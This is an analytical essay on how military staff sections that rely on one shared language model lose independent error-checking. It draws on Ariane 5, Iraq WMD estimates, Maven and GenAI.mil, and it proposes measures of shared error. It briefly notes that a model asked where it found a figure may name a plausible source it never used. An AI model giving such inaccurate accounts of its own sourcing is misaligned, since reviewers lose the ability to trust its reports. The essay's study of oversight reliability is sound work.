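# Correlated errors when one language model replaces many independent military staff estimates

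## Staff estimates and why their independence matters

A military headquarters is the group of officers and specialists who help a commander decide what a force should do and who turn the decision into orders. No one person can follow the enemy, the force's own units and its supplies at once, so the headquarters divides the work among staff sections, each responsible for one function. Dividing the work also gives the commander checks on a plan. A supply officer may notice that the plan needs more fuel than the roads can carry, and an intelligence officer may notice that it works only if the enemy stays where it is.

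Armies have begun to try large language models for some of this work. These programs learn patterns from very large amounts of text and write text on request. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) mentions several years of US Army trials in planning events and command exercises. If several sections use the same model, one mistake can reach all of them, and officers who seem to be checking each other may be reading the same answer several times.

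### What the sections do and what they produce

US joint headquarters, which combine more than one armed service, label their intelligence section J-2, operations J-3 and logistics J-4. According to *Joint Logistics* (2023), the US doctrine manual on supply and movement, a command's intelligence planners provide a baseline assessment of the surroundings and the enemy's capabilities, objectives and weak points. The manual describes operations and logistics at the level of the national Joint Staff, where the J-3 coordinates which forces go where and the J-4 integrates logistics planning and helps set priorities when commands compete for scarce resources. A field headquarters divides the work the same way on a smaller scale. Its operations section works out how the units will carry out the mission, and its logistics section works out whether they will have the fuel, ammunition and transport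 to do it.

Each section keeps a staff estimate, its judgement of the situation and of what the situation allows or rules out. The US Army calls this a "running estimate" because the section updates it continuously. *Staff Processes in LSCO Pt. 2* (Villanueva, Harrell and colleagues, 2024), a paper on large-scale combat operations, quotes the Army's definition, which covers whether the current operation is going as the commander intends and whether "planned future operations are supportable". The paper also reproduces a template from a 2022 field manual. A section following the template first describes how terrain, weather, enemy forces, friendly forces and civilians affect its own function, and lists its facts and assumptions. It then restates the mission, analyses and ranks the courses of action (the alternative plans that the staff prepares and compares), and recommends the one it can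 best support.

Suppose a division has to cross a river, either by a road bridge that is still standing or by floating bridges that it would put down ten kilometres downstream. The intelligence section judges that enemy reserves could reach the road bridge in ten hours and the downstream site in twenty. The operations section judges that the crossing would take eight hours by road bridge and sixteen by floating bridge. The logistics section prefers the road bridge because heavy fuel trucks can use it afterwards. The staff plays through both courses of action against likely enemy moves and compares the sections' rankings in a table, and then the commander chooses. The choice depends on a few judgements, such as whether the road bridge will carry a tank, and a mistake in one of them can decide the battle.

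Villanueva and colleagues complain that staffs give commanders too much raw data and no conclusion. They recommend briefing conclusions and recommendations first. If two, four and three make nine, the commander needs to hear "nine", and the staff should be ready to show the rest when asked. That is sensible advice for a busy commander, but it makes it harder to judge whether the staff sections provide independent checks, because sections that each report "nine" look the same whether they added up separate figures or copied the same ones. Someone therefore has to ask routinely to see the working.

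### Two kinds of check

Staff sections check each other in two ways, and shared errors damage each of them differently.

In a same-question check, several people answer one question, such as whether a bridge will hold a 60-tonne tank. An engineer inspects the supports, an intelligence analyst studies photographs of what the enemy has driven across, and a transport officer looks up the bridge's rating. If they put its limit at 50, 62 and 68 tonnes, the average is 60, and an estimate that is too low partly cancels one that is too high. For a yes-or-no answer, they can vote. The familiar arguments for the wisdom of groups apply to this kind of check, but only when people make different errors. If all three read the same wrong rating, their average will be just as wrong.

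In a constraint check, one section's result limits what another section can do. If the operations section wants to attack on Tuesday and the fuel arrives on Thursday, averaging the dates doesn't help, because there would still be no fuel on Wednesday. The check works when the conflict becomes visible and somebody has to resolve it. *Joint Logistics* includes several such arrangements. US Transportation Command, which moves forces and supplies around the world, analyses whether it can meet other commands' transport requirements, and the J-5, the section for strategic plans, works with the J-4, the logistics section, so that plans take account of resources.

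Shared error can undermine a constraint check even though the two sections are answering different questions. Suppose the operations section plans to move 200 armoured vehicles and uses a reference table that lists consumption at 1,000 litres per vehicle per day, for a total of 200,000 litres a day. The logistics section finds that the roads can carry 250,000 litres a day and approves the plan. In deep mud, however, each vehicle burns 1,500 litres a day, so the real need is 300,000. The logistics section missed the shortfall because it took its demand figure from the same table. If it had worked out demand from its own records of last week's fuel issues, the two sections' figures would have differed and someone would have asked why.

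So a constraint check often includes a same-question check. The sections answer different questions, but both depend on a common quantity (here, litres per vehicle), and the conflict shows only if at least one of them has that quantity right. Most of the checking between intelligence, operations and logistics is constraint checking, so voting theory is a poor guide to it. A designer has to identify the common quantities and find out where each section gets them.

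### Independence is about errors

Two estimates are independent, in the sense that matters for checking, when their errors are unrelated given the truth. Once the facts of the case are fixed, learning that one section has made a mistake should tell you nothing about whether another has made one too. In symbols, if A and B stand for "the first section errs" and "the second section errs", independence means

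P(A and B | truth) = P(A | truth) × P(B | truth).

The words "given the truth" are needed because good estimators tend to agree even when their errors are unrelated. If there are forty tanks in a wood, two competent scouts will both report about forty because that is how many there are. Their errors are related if, when one scout reports sixty, the other becomes more likely to report sixty as well, perhaps because both counted the same decoys.

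Disagreement in a staff meeting is weak evidence that the estimates are independent checks on each other. An officer could ask one language model to write first as a cautious logistics planner and then as a bold operations planner. The two texts might recommend opposite courses of action and still rely on the same wrong bridge rating. Independent estimates can also agree, as when two sections reach the same recommendation from separate evidence.

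The definition also needs a truth to measure errors against, and parts of a staff estimate may not have one. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which have no objectively correct solution. Identifying an enemy vehicle is a puzzle, but Pfaff considers predicting the enemy commander's intent a mystery. Even the outcome may not show whether the judgement was sound, because a failed plan may still have been the best one available, and a successful plan may have rested on a spurious correlation. This limits what anyone can measure, but a judgement about intent usually implies something that people can check later, such as whether the reserve moved before Friday. When it doesn't, a headquarters can still ask whether two sections drew on separate evidence, but it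 cannot count their errors.

Suppose draft plans contain 1,000 mistakes, and three officers check every draft, each missing 10% of the mistakes. If their misses are independent, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of the mistakes, which is one mistake. If they all miss the same mistakes, 100 get through. Testing the officers individually would not reveal the difference, because each catches 90% of the mistakes in both cases.

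### Ariane 5 and common-mode failure

Engineers use the term "common-mode failure" for cases where several supposedly separate safeguards fail at once from one shared cause. The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996, is a clear example.

*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) describes two inertial reference systems, the units that measure a rocket's attitude and movement. They had identical hardware and ran identical software. One was active, and the main computer could switch to the other, on standby, if the active unit failed. The software came almost unchanged from the earlier Ariane 4. It included a routine for aligning the unit before launch, which served no purpose after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of an Ariane 4 requirement.

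That routine converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, so the number exceeded that limit and the conversion raised an error. The specification required the unit's processor to shut down after any such error. The back-up unit stopped first, and the active unit stopped for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer had no working unit to switch to and treated the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke up. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary, calls the two failures simultaneous, and the gap between them made no difference to the rocket.

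Lions traces the design to a habit in the Ariane programme of guarding only against random hardware failures. A second identical unit protects well against those, since two sets of gyroscopes seldom break in the same second, but it gave no protection against a design error. Both units were physically healthy when their software switched them off.

The people checking the rocket also failed together, and their case is closer to that of a military staff. Engineers found seven variables at risk in the software's conversions. They protected four and left three unprotected, reasoning that the values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This was wrong for the horizontal velocity variable. Partners at several contractual levels had agreed to leave the three unprotected. They had also agreed to omit Ariane 5's trajectory from the unit's specification, so the equipment was not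 tested against that trajectory. The people simulating whole flights used software substitutes for the two units, partly because they thought the real ones should count as fully qualified. Each group relied on another's work, and nobody tested the real unit against Ariane 5's trajectory before the launch. Lions concludes that a ground test of the unit under simulated flight conditions would have exposed the fault.

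The comparison with a headquarters is imperfect. The two units performed the same calculation on nearly the same input, so their errors overlapped completely. Staff sections ask a language model different questions, and its answers vary with the wording, so some of its mistakes will affect some sections but not others.

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or near-identical ones. Each may decide better with it than without it, but its mistakes appear in all their decisions at once. A headquarters can become a small monoculture. For example, *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) describes a staff college experiment in which one AI agent wrote the running estimates for every function.

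### Human staffs were never fully independent

Such a headquarters should be compared with a real staff, whose officers are never perfectly independent. They learn the same doctrine at the same schools, read the same reports and answer to the same commander. Under the Army template that Villanueva and colleagues reproduce, all staffs are to use the same criteria to evaluate courses of action, because the commander could not otherwise compare the results. But if the criteria leave out refugees on the roads, every section's comparison may leave them out too.

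Little territory changed hands in Vietnam, so the number of enemy dead, or "body count", became a leading American measure of progress. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, recounts how units exaggerated enemy losses and played down their own to please their superiors. Any estimate of enemy strength that started from those reports was distorted too, however carefully the officer worked. Because the units had the same reason to inflate enemy losses, their errors ran in the same direction, and adding more reports did not cancel them. Gallitelli cites a study by General Douglas Kinnard in which only 2% of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure of success. Some of that doubt may be hindsight, but it suggests that officers can keep using a shared number they distrust.

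The useful comparison, then, is between a staff that already shares some blind spots and the same staff after it adopts a language model. The staff can lose enough independence that more mistakes get past it even though each officer misses fewer, as a second example with made-up figures shows. Take the 1,000 mistakes and three officers from before. Suppose that shared doctrine and reports make all three miss the same 20, and that each misses another 80 independently. Each officer still misses 10%, and about 20 mistakes get past all three. Now suppose they all use the same model and each misses only 60, but 50 of those are the same for all three. Each officer would do better when tested alone, but about 50 mistakes would get past all three, more than twice as many as before.

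## Listing what the sections' estimates share

In the example comparing officers with and without a shared model, the result depended on how many mistakes the officers had in common. Nobody in a working headquarters knows that number. To estimate it, someone first has to list the models, instructions, reports and people that the estimates share, mostly by asking people where they got their material.

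### Taking the inventory

A designer should begin with the judgements that would change the plan if they were wrong, because a division's running estimates contain hundreds of statements and tracing them all would take too long. For the river crossing described earlier, a handful of judgements would be enough, starting with the road bridge's load limit.

For each judgement, the designer asks every section that relies on it where it came from. The section should name the model and version that wrote the text, the model's instructions, the documents and data it drew on, and the person who checked the result. The designer then traces each document back to a source that doesn't rest on another text, such as a measurement, a photograph or a person who saw the bridge, because two sections may cite different documents that go back to one inspection.

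The designer enters the results in a table with a row for each part and a column for each section. Any part that two or more sections use is a shared part. Next to each shared part, the designer writes what could contradict it and who in the headquarters has that information. If nobody has it, the headquarters has no check on that judgement, no matter how many officers have signed it.

Product names don't reliably show which tools share a language model. The Pentagon's main AI software for intelligence, targeting and command is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes several of its tools. Maven Threads analyses documents that users upload, and Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants. Both ran on the same language model, which at the time was Anthropic's Claude. An officer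 who used Threads to check an assistant's answer would therefore have been checking it with the model that produced it.

The software has to log the model version, the instructions and the passages it retrieved for each answer. Asking the model afterwards where it found a figure is unreliable, because it can name a plausible source that it never used. A designer can confirm a log entry by removing one part and running the question again. If removing one report changes the bridge's rating in three estimates, all three depended on that report. Otherwise, the figure came from somewhere else, possibly the model's training.

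### The model and its instructions

The base model is the trained language model underneath a tool, and its faults tend to recur across tasks. Suppose a model's answers tend to credit units with all the vehicles on their organisation charts. The intelligence section asks about an enemy brigade and reads that it has 90 tanks, although it has lost 40. The operations section asks about its own brigade and also reads 90, although 20 are under repair. The logistics section then orders fuel for 90. These errors look unrelated, and each section might correct its own without telling the others. The same kind of mistake appearing in unrelated products, and persisting when people reword the question or supply better documents, is a sign of a base-model fault. Using another company's model may not fix it, since models from different companies can share faults.

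Standing instructions can do similar damage, and the officers using a tool often can't see them. A system prompt reaches the model before any user's question. An agent template packages such instructions with tools and a sequence of steps for others to reuse. Suppose a good planner writes a template that asks for the enemy's most likely action but forgets to ask for the most dangerous one. The intelligence section uses it and describes one enemy action. The operations section plans against that action, and the logistics section puts its depots where they would be safe from it. Nothing in the three products is false, but they all omit the most dangerous action. They may also share headings and phrasing, which is a clue that they have a common source. Printing the templates and reading them side by side is an easy way to find the gap.

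Instructions can outlast the model they were written for. Reuters reporters Jeans and Stone wrote in March 2026 that Maven used multiple prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's Claude code. If a headquarters replaces its model but keeps its prompts, only the model's row in the inventory changes, and the sections' estimates still share the prompts.

### Documents, feeds and recycled summaries

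When a model works from a document store, software searches the store for passages that resemble the question and adds the closest ones to the model's input. An old report can resemble the question as closely as a new one, so it may come up for every section that asks about the same place. The usual sign of a shared source is the same figure, to the last digit, in several estimates. *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (Stenson, 2026) reports a small case in which an AI tool based a test question on an outdated manual, and the error was caught only because the person writing the test was an expert on the topic.

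A data feed is a stream of incoming information, such as drone video or the reported positions of units. If a feed freezes for six hours, the map keeps showing the last known positions. The intelligence section reports that the enemy hasn't moved, the operations section plans an attack on a wood the enemy has left, and the logistics section puts a fuel point on the road the enemy is now using. Staff can detect the freeze from time stamps or from reports by people who don't use the feed. According to CSIS, the Maven deployment at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Having that many sources gives some protection, but only one of them may cover a particular bridge or tank.

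Enemy deception makes shared feeds more dangerous. An accidental fault may do no harm, but a deceiver picks the error that will do the most damage and the feed that the most people believe. Dummy vehicles, false radio traffic and planted documents are old methods, but they achieve more for the same effort when every section of a headquarters reads the same feed. Missing evidence often reveals deception. An armoured brigade that appears in photographs but burns no fuel and leaves no tracks probably consists of dummy vehicles. A logistics officer is well placed to notice this, but only by checking something other than the photographs.

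The sections' estimates also share earlier AI output when people save it back into the document store. For example, the model writes that the enemy reserve is "probably" in the wood. A summary omits the "probably", and the next day another section retrieves the summary and treats it as a report. By the third day, the reserve's location in the wood appears as fact in several documents, all based on one guess. The signs of this are confidence that rises without new observations and citations that lead only to other summaries.

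*AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Weist, 2026) describes a staff college exercise that used such a loop deliberately. For two weeks, 61 students acted as a division staff while a language model played the corps headquarters above them. The model used doctrine, the corps order and the students' own briefing slides to produce intelligence updates, damage assessments and reports on neighbouring units. The faculty fed its summaries back in, and by the third day it was projecting the enemy's order of march and objectives five days ahead. Its intelligence and executive summaries averaged 20 pages, while earlier classes had rarely seen more than three. Weist considers the loop the most significant discovery of the exercise, but also warns of plausible errors and officers who accept them uncritically. The loop makes sense in an exercise, where the enemy is invented and earlier summaries can be treated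 as fact, but a real enemy would not be bound by them.

### Reviewers who learned on one tool

Human reviewers can share a blind spot if they all learned to check the same tool, because the mistakes they have seen it make teach them which answers need a second look. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies people's over-reliance on machines. Kahn worried that after the change of models, staff would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the replacement made new ones. In an inventory, this blind spot shows up when reviewers in different sections keep correcting the same few things and outsiders later find kinds of errors that none of the reviewers corrected.

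Wilcox and Metcalf describe two July 2025 exercises at the US Army War College in which review failed in other ways. The teams used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network.

On 18 July, a team in a war game about the Pacific asked Donovan for a solution as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked valid but did not account for limited resources. The team realised this about thirty minutes into play, but one member still deferred to the tool, saying, "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay. Wilcox and Metcalf treat the episode as a case of anchoring, the pull of a first answer on later judgement. The team member's defence also provided no independent check, because it relied on the system that had written the plan.

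In an exercise on 1 July, new Army strategists proposed how the United States should respond to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their proposal was far less aggressive than the model's, so anyone comparing the two would have seen healthy disagreement. But both left out Taiwan. The lead facilitator noticed, and said students had been leaving it out since it faded from the news. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that the model cannot reason about things without precedent. One exercise can't support so broad a claim. A simpler explanation is that the students and the model both worked from the scenario, which didn't mention Taiwan either. A shared omission is harder to find than a shared error because no sentence in either document is wrong, so someone has to check both documents against a list of topics from outside.

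Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence anecdotal, and GPT-4o is far behind the models of late 2026, so the exercises don't show how often a current model would fail to account for resources. Even with a better model, a reviewer whose only evidence for a plan was the model's approval would have no second source.

### An outdated bridge report

Suppose that in March engineers inspect a road bridge and rate it at 70 tonnes. Their report goes into the headquarters' document store. In June a flood washes gravel from under one pier. In September another engineer team inspects the bridge and lowers the limit to 40 tonnes, but files its report in the engineer battalion's own folder, so it doesn't reach the document store. In October the division plans to cross the bridge.

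The intelligence section asks the model which crossings can take heavy vehicles. The software retrieves the March report, and the model writes a summary that rates the bridge as usable by tanks. An officer sees the bridge standing in that morning's drone video and approves the summary, which goes into the store.

The operations section asks for the fastest route for a battalion of 60-tonne tanks. The software now finds two documents about the bridge, the March report and the intelligence summary, which agree. The model routes the tanks over the bridge, and the draft plan also goes into the store.

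The logistics section asks for a fuel schedule. The software retrieves the intelligence summary and the draft plan, and the model writes a schedule in which fuel trucks cross behind the tanks. A logistics officer confirms that the road can carry that many trucks in one night and approves the schedule.

The commander sees that three sections agree, with five citations between them. Those citations lead to three documents and one out-of-date inspection. At best, an engineer at the bridge stops the first tank on the night of the crossing. The loaded fuel trucks weigh 35 tonnes and can cross, so some of the fuel may end up on the far bank while the tanks turn round and drive to another crossing.

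This is what an inventory of that one judgement would look like.

| Shared part | Intelligence | Operations | Logistics | What could contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Model A | Model A | Model A | An officer's own working, or another model |
| Instructions | Common template | Common template | Common template | A planner who starts from the commander's order |
| Document store | March report | March report | March report, through the two AI products | The September inspection, in the engineers' folder |
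| Data feed | Drone video | Not used | Not used | An inspection of the piers below the waterline |
| Earlier AI products | None | Intelligence summary | Intelligence summary and draft plan | The March report itself, with its date |
| Reviewers | Trained on Model A | Trained on Model A | Trained on Model A | An engineer who knows bridges |

The drone video confirms that the bridge is standing but cannot show how much weight it will bear, so it is not a second source for the load limit, though it is easy to mistake for one. Giving each section a different model wouldn't have helped, since any competent model would have read "70 tonnes" correctly. The best clue that the estimates share a source is that all three use exactly 70 tonnes and none gives a date for the inspection. Asking when somebody last inspected the piers would have been enough to expose the problem.

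A shared store also has an advantage, because one correction could have reached all three sections if the September report had been added to it. The software would have to select the newer report over older ones, and someone would have to withdraw the summary and the draft plan and run the estimates again. Otherwise the old figure would remain in the documents that quoted it.

An outdated record played a similar part in a real strike. On 28 February 2026, American forces hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing an estimated 120 children. Just Security, a journal of law and policy, reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency still coded the building as part of a military base, although satellite images showed a school. Officers at Central Command reportedly drew up the coordinates from that entry without checking it against current images. An analyst had flagged the change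 in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, but in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three CNN sources who said officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence.

The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* do not blame AI, and a stale record can lead to such a strike without it. Minab is also evidence against a simple rule that sharing is bad. Everyone used the database that contained the error, but the correction was kept where few people would see it. Central Command needed one shared, current record and someone to check it against a fresh photograph.

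### The 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons

Human analysts have made the same mistake on a much larger scale. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies jointly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most also judged that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion of 2003, searchers found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (2004) and a presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb (2005) each traced how so many agencies had come to agree.

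The claim that Iraq made biological agents in mobile factories came almost entirely from an Iraqi engineer in Germany codenamed Curveball. German intelligence questioned him and passed his information to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated nearly a hundred reports based on it. The commission concluded that he had made up the story. A few other people seemed to confirm it, but the agency had already issued a notice in May 2002 that one of them was a fabricator. His claims still entered the October estimate because the reports of them were used without the warning. British assessments also relied on material from an allied service about Iraqi biological agents, which Lord Butler's review (2004) found seriously flawed. An ally's agreement may not be independent confirmation, because the ally may have used the same source.

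Shared satellite imagery misled the analysts of chemical weapons. They relied heavily on photographs of a type of tanker truck that they associated with moving such weapons, and they saw more activity at the suspect sites in 2002. The commission pointed out that the satellites had also begun photographing those sites more often, which may explain some of the apparent increase.

The Senate committee described a further fault, which it called "layering". Analysts built new judgements on old ones without carrying the doubts forward, much as the recycled summary loses its "probably". Senior officials saw the result in their daily briefings, where the commission found that repeated items gave the impression of many corroborating reports when there were very few sources.

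Some agencies did dissent, and several dissents came from people with their own expertise. Centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy doubted that Iraq's aluminium tubes were meant for enriching uranium. Air Force intelligence, which knew about drones, doubted that Iraq was building its drones mainly to spread chemical or biological agents. Neither dissent changed the overall judgement.

An inventory of sources would have included Curveball, but probably not the belief, which most of the analysts already held, that Saddam Hussein was hiding weapons as he had before 1991. People rarely cite such beliefs, so a designer has to ask each section what it took for granted and add the answers to the table. With a language model, such assumptions may come from the training or the system prompt, where the officers who use it are even less likely to notice them.

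### What American headquarters share now

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general portal for AI tools, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini as its only model. By early July 2026 it had almost 1.7 million users, out of a workforce of about three million (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). The portal added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and of Grok on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*), and by late September more than two million people had used it in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). It handles sensitive but unclassified work, so most wartime estimates would be written elsewhere. It can still spread common instructions, because ChatGPT users there can work with custom GPTs, which are saved set-ups for particular tasks. *All About GenAI.mil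 Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes one team that streamlines workflows for both the 82nd Airborne Division and the corps above it.

Maven is closer to the estimates themselves. All the combatant commands, the US headquarters responsible for a region or a function, use it to analyse intelligence and operations data. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* describes work to add readiness, supply chains and budgets, and quotes the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, saying that Maven has already replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems. Copying data between those systems was a nuisance, but some of them may have held figures that disagreed with the others. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Stanley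 told the same conference that the Pentagon was not yet good at joining up its logistics data, so some logistics sections probably still keep their own figures. A designer should find out which of those figures are worth keeping separate before the data is fully joined up.

The language model inside Maven has changed during the year. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits on military use of Claude, and a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, said in September that Maven had moved off Claude months earlier and that about 90% of the whole transition was complete. On 11 October Palantir's technology chief,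 Shyam Sankar, said that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, and he listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves (Stan, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, 2026). An inventory from January would therefore list the wrong model by the autumn. Each inventory needs a date, and somebody has to redo it when a part changes.

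Less is public about individual staffs. In *1st Armored Division employs AI to sharpen combat edge*, Moore (2026) reports that the division's personnel section has used AI to analyse pay records, its logistics section to draft operation orders and its operations section to summarise commanders' briefings. The article shows that AI is spreading across a staff, but Moore doesn't name the tools or mention the intelligence section, so it doesn't show that the sections share a model. An operations officer there says that people refine every product before it reaches a commander. How well this guards against errors depends on whether those people have other information or are only polishing the text.

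The doctrine writers matter because everyone else reads their work. They use AI to search hundreds of historical texts, start drafts and check grammar, and Stenson reports a promise that humans will review every line a model produces. An error the reviewers missed would reach officers through their training and models through the document store, and the officers and models would then appear to confirm each other.

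American headquarters now have access to several models, but that is different from using them as separate checks. According to Vincent, Michael said it was a mistake to have relied on a single model because it might fall behind its rivals, and that the models suit different missions. An official told Vincent that the aim for GenAI.mil was to avoid dependence on one supplier. These are sensible reasons to buy several models, but none involves comparing one model's answer with another's.

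Sankar said that the people who build applications choose the models. All three sections might then choose the same one because it is the fastest. If intelligence instead chooses Grok and logistics chooses ChatGPT, the headquarters uses two models but may still put each question to only one. Two models check a bridge's rating only if both work it out, neither sees the other's answer first, and someone compares the results. Even then, if both take the rating from the same March report, the comparison can catch a misreading of the report but not an error in it.

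## Measuring whether estimates fail together

An inventory lists what the sections' estimates share, but a headquarters has to count mistakes to learn how much harm the sharing does, because two sections may catch most of the errors of a model they share, or make the same errors with different models. The headquarters can put past questions to the sections and count how often they are wrong together, or it can plant known mistakes in an exercise and count how many no section catches.

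### Scoring the sections on past questions

Staff sections mostly answer different questions, so the designer needs some questions that more than one section can answer. Good ones can come from the common quantities behind constraint checks, such as how much fuel a vehicle burns in mud or how long a battalion takes to cross a river. Someone outside the sections writes the answer key in advance from fuel receipts, engineers' measurements and other first-hand records.

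Each section then answers every question alone, with the model, instructions and documents it would use in an operation, and logs its answer before seeing anyone else's. Officers should get the questions in different orders. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which set out a measure of shared error for comparing people with image-recognition software, recommends this because people make more mistakes as they tire. If everyone is tired when they reach the same question, they may all get it wrong for that reason alone.

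Suppose the operations and logistics sections answer 100 questions, with these results.

| | Logistics right | Logistics wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operations right | 74 | 6 |
| Operations wrong | 6 | 14 |

Each section is wrong on 20 of the 100 questions, and both are wrong on 14. The simplest measure is overall agreement, the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong. Here it is 88%, but the designer can learn very little from that figure. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance. Two sections that each made five mistakes, all on different questions, would agree on 90 of the 100 questions and share no errors.

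The staff college experiment mentioned earlier used a measure of this kind. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* compares a brief by two students and their AI agents with one by a 14-student staff. It rates the AI brief 60% equivalent to the human one, or 90% when slides that depended on graphics are excluded. An exact match would have scored 100%, so a mistake shared by both briefs would have raised the score.

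A second measure is how often the two sections gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses it for multiple-choice tests. If the sections gave the same wrong answer on 10 of the 14 questions both got wrong, the figure is 71%. On questions with three wrong options, random guessing would produce 33%. The measure is useless for yes-or-no questions, because two wrong answers always match. It also doesn't show how often the sections fail together, since a pair that was wrong together only once could score 100%.

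*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) combines whether two estimates are both wrong with whether they give the same wrong answer. At least one section was wrong on 26 questions. Both were wrong on 14 of those, and they gave the same wrong answer on 10, or 38% of the 26. A staff should report shared errors and identical wrong answers separately, because identical answers are harder to notice as errors. If two sections put a bridge's limit at 50 and 70 tonnes when it is actually 40, someone will probably ask why they differ. Two estimates of 70 would not prompt that question.

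The third measure is error correlation. If the sections' errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of the questions. They are both wrong on 14%, which is 10 points more. With these error rates the excess could be at most 16 points, if they made all 20 mistakes together. The correlation is the actual excess divided by that maximum:

(0.14 − 0.04) / √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.10 / 0.16 = 0.63.

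In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) interpret such a number as a rate of copying. When two estimators are equally accurate, a value of 0.63 is what you would see if one copied the other on 63% of the questions and answered the rest independently.

The correlation is harder to interpret when one section is much better than the other. If operations is wrong on 5 questions and logistics is wrong on 20, including the same 5, then logistics catches none of the operations section's mistakes, yet the correlation is only 0.46. It helps to report how often the other section was right when the better section was wrong. In the table, that is 6 out of 20 questions, or 30%.

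The number of joint errors matters most to the commander, and it depends on accuracy as well as correlation. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) expresses the joint error rate as the rate expected by chance plus a term that grows with the correlation. Two sections with independent errors that each got 40 questions wrong would share about 16 errors, more than the 14 here. A headquarters that replaced a good model with a worse one could therefore lower the correlation and still let more shared errors through.

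Quantities such as fuel demand need a slightly different treatment, because estimates of them are rarely exact. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested 15 language models on rough numerical estimates. They scored each answer by the logarithm of its ratio to the truth, so that an estimate ten times too high scores +1 and one ten times too low scores −1. The designer can then correlate two sections' scores over all the questions. A few very large errors can inflate the correlation. The average correlation between the models was 0.83, but it fell to between 0.64 and 0.67 when Fortuna and Bertalanič limited the influence of extreme items.

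Correlation also misses a constant bias. If both sections always underestimate fuel demand by about 20%, and the small variations around that figure are unrelated, the correlation between their errors will be zero. The designer should report each section's average error next to the correlation.

### Four traps in the scores

A wrong answer key can make correct answers look like shared errors. Suppose two sections each make ten real mistakes in 100 questions, with one in common, as chance predicts. If the key is wrong on five other questions that both got right, each section seems to have made 15 mistakes, with six in common, and the correlation between their errors rises from zero to 0.29. Someone with first-hand evidence should recheck the questions on which the sections agree with each other but not with the key, along with a sample of the others, because an audit limited to apparent shared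 errors can only lower the count. Fortuna and Bertalanič's audit flagged 5.5% of their questions as possible errors in the key. Removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%, so the key was not the main cause of the shared error.

Using a language model to write the answer key creates the opposite problem, because the key then counts any mistake the model shares with a staff section as correct. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason.

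Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check for some live judgements that have no answer key yet. A tester puts a claim and its opposite to each model separately, for example "the bridge will carry a 60-tonne tank" and "the bridge will not carry a 60-tonne tank". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that both accept both share an error, whichever claim is true. In their example, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs and contradict themselves in 6 of those. The tester finds those 6 but misses the other 4, which look like confident, correct answers, so a clean result on this test doesn't show that the models share no errors.

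The second problem is that errors can also be correlated because some questions are hard for everyone. If 29 of the 100 questions are hard, and each section independently gets 70% of those wrong and all the easy ones right, each will make about 20 mistakes, with about 14 in common, as in the table. So a correlation of 0.63 doesn't prove that the sections share a source.

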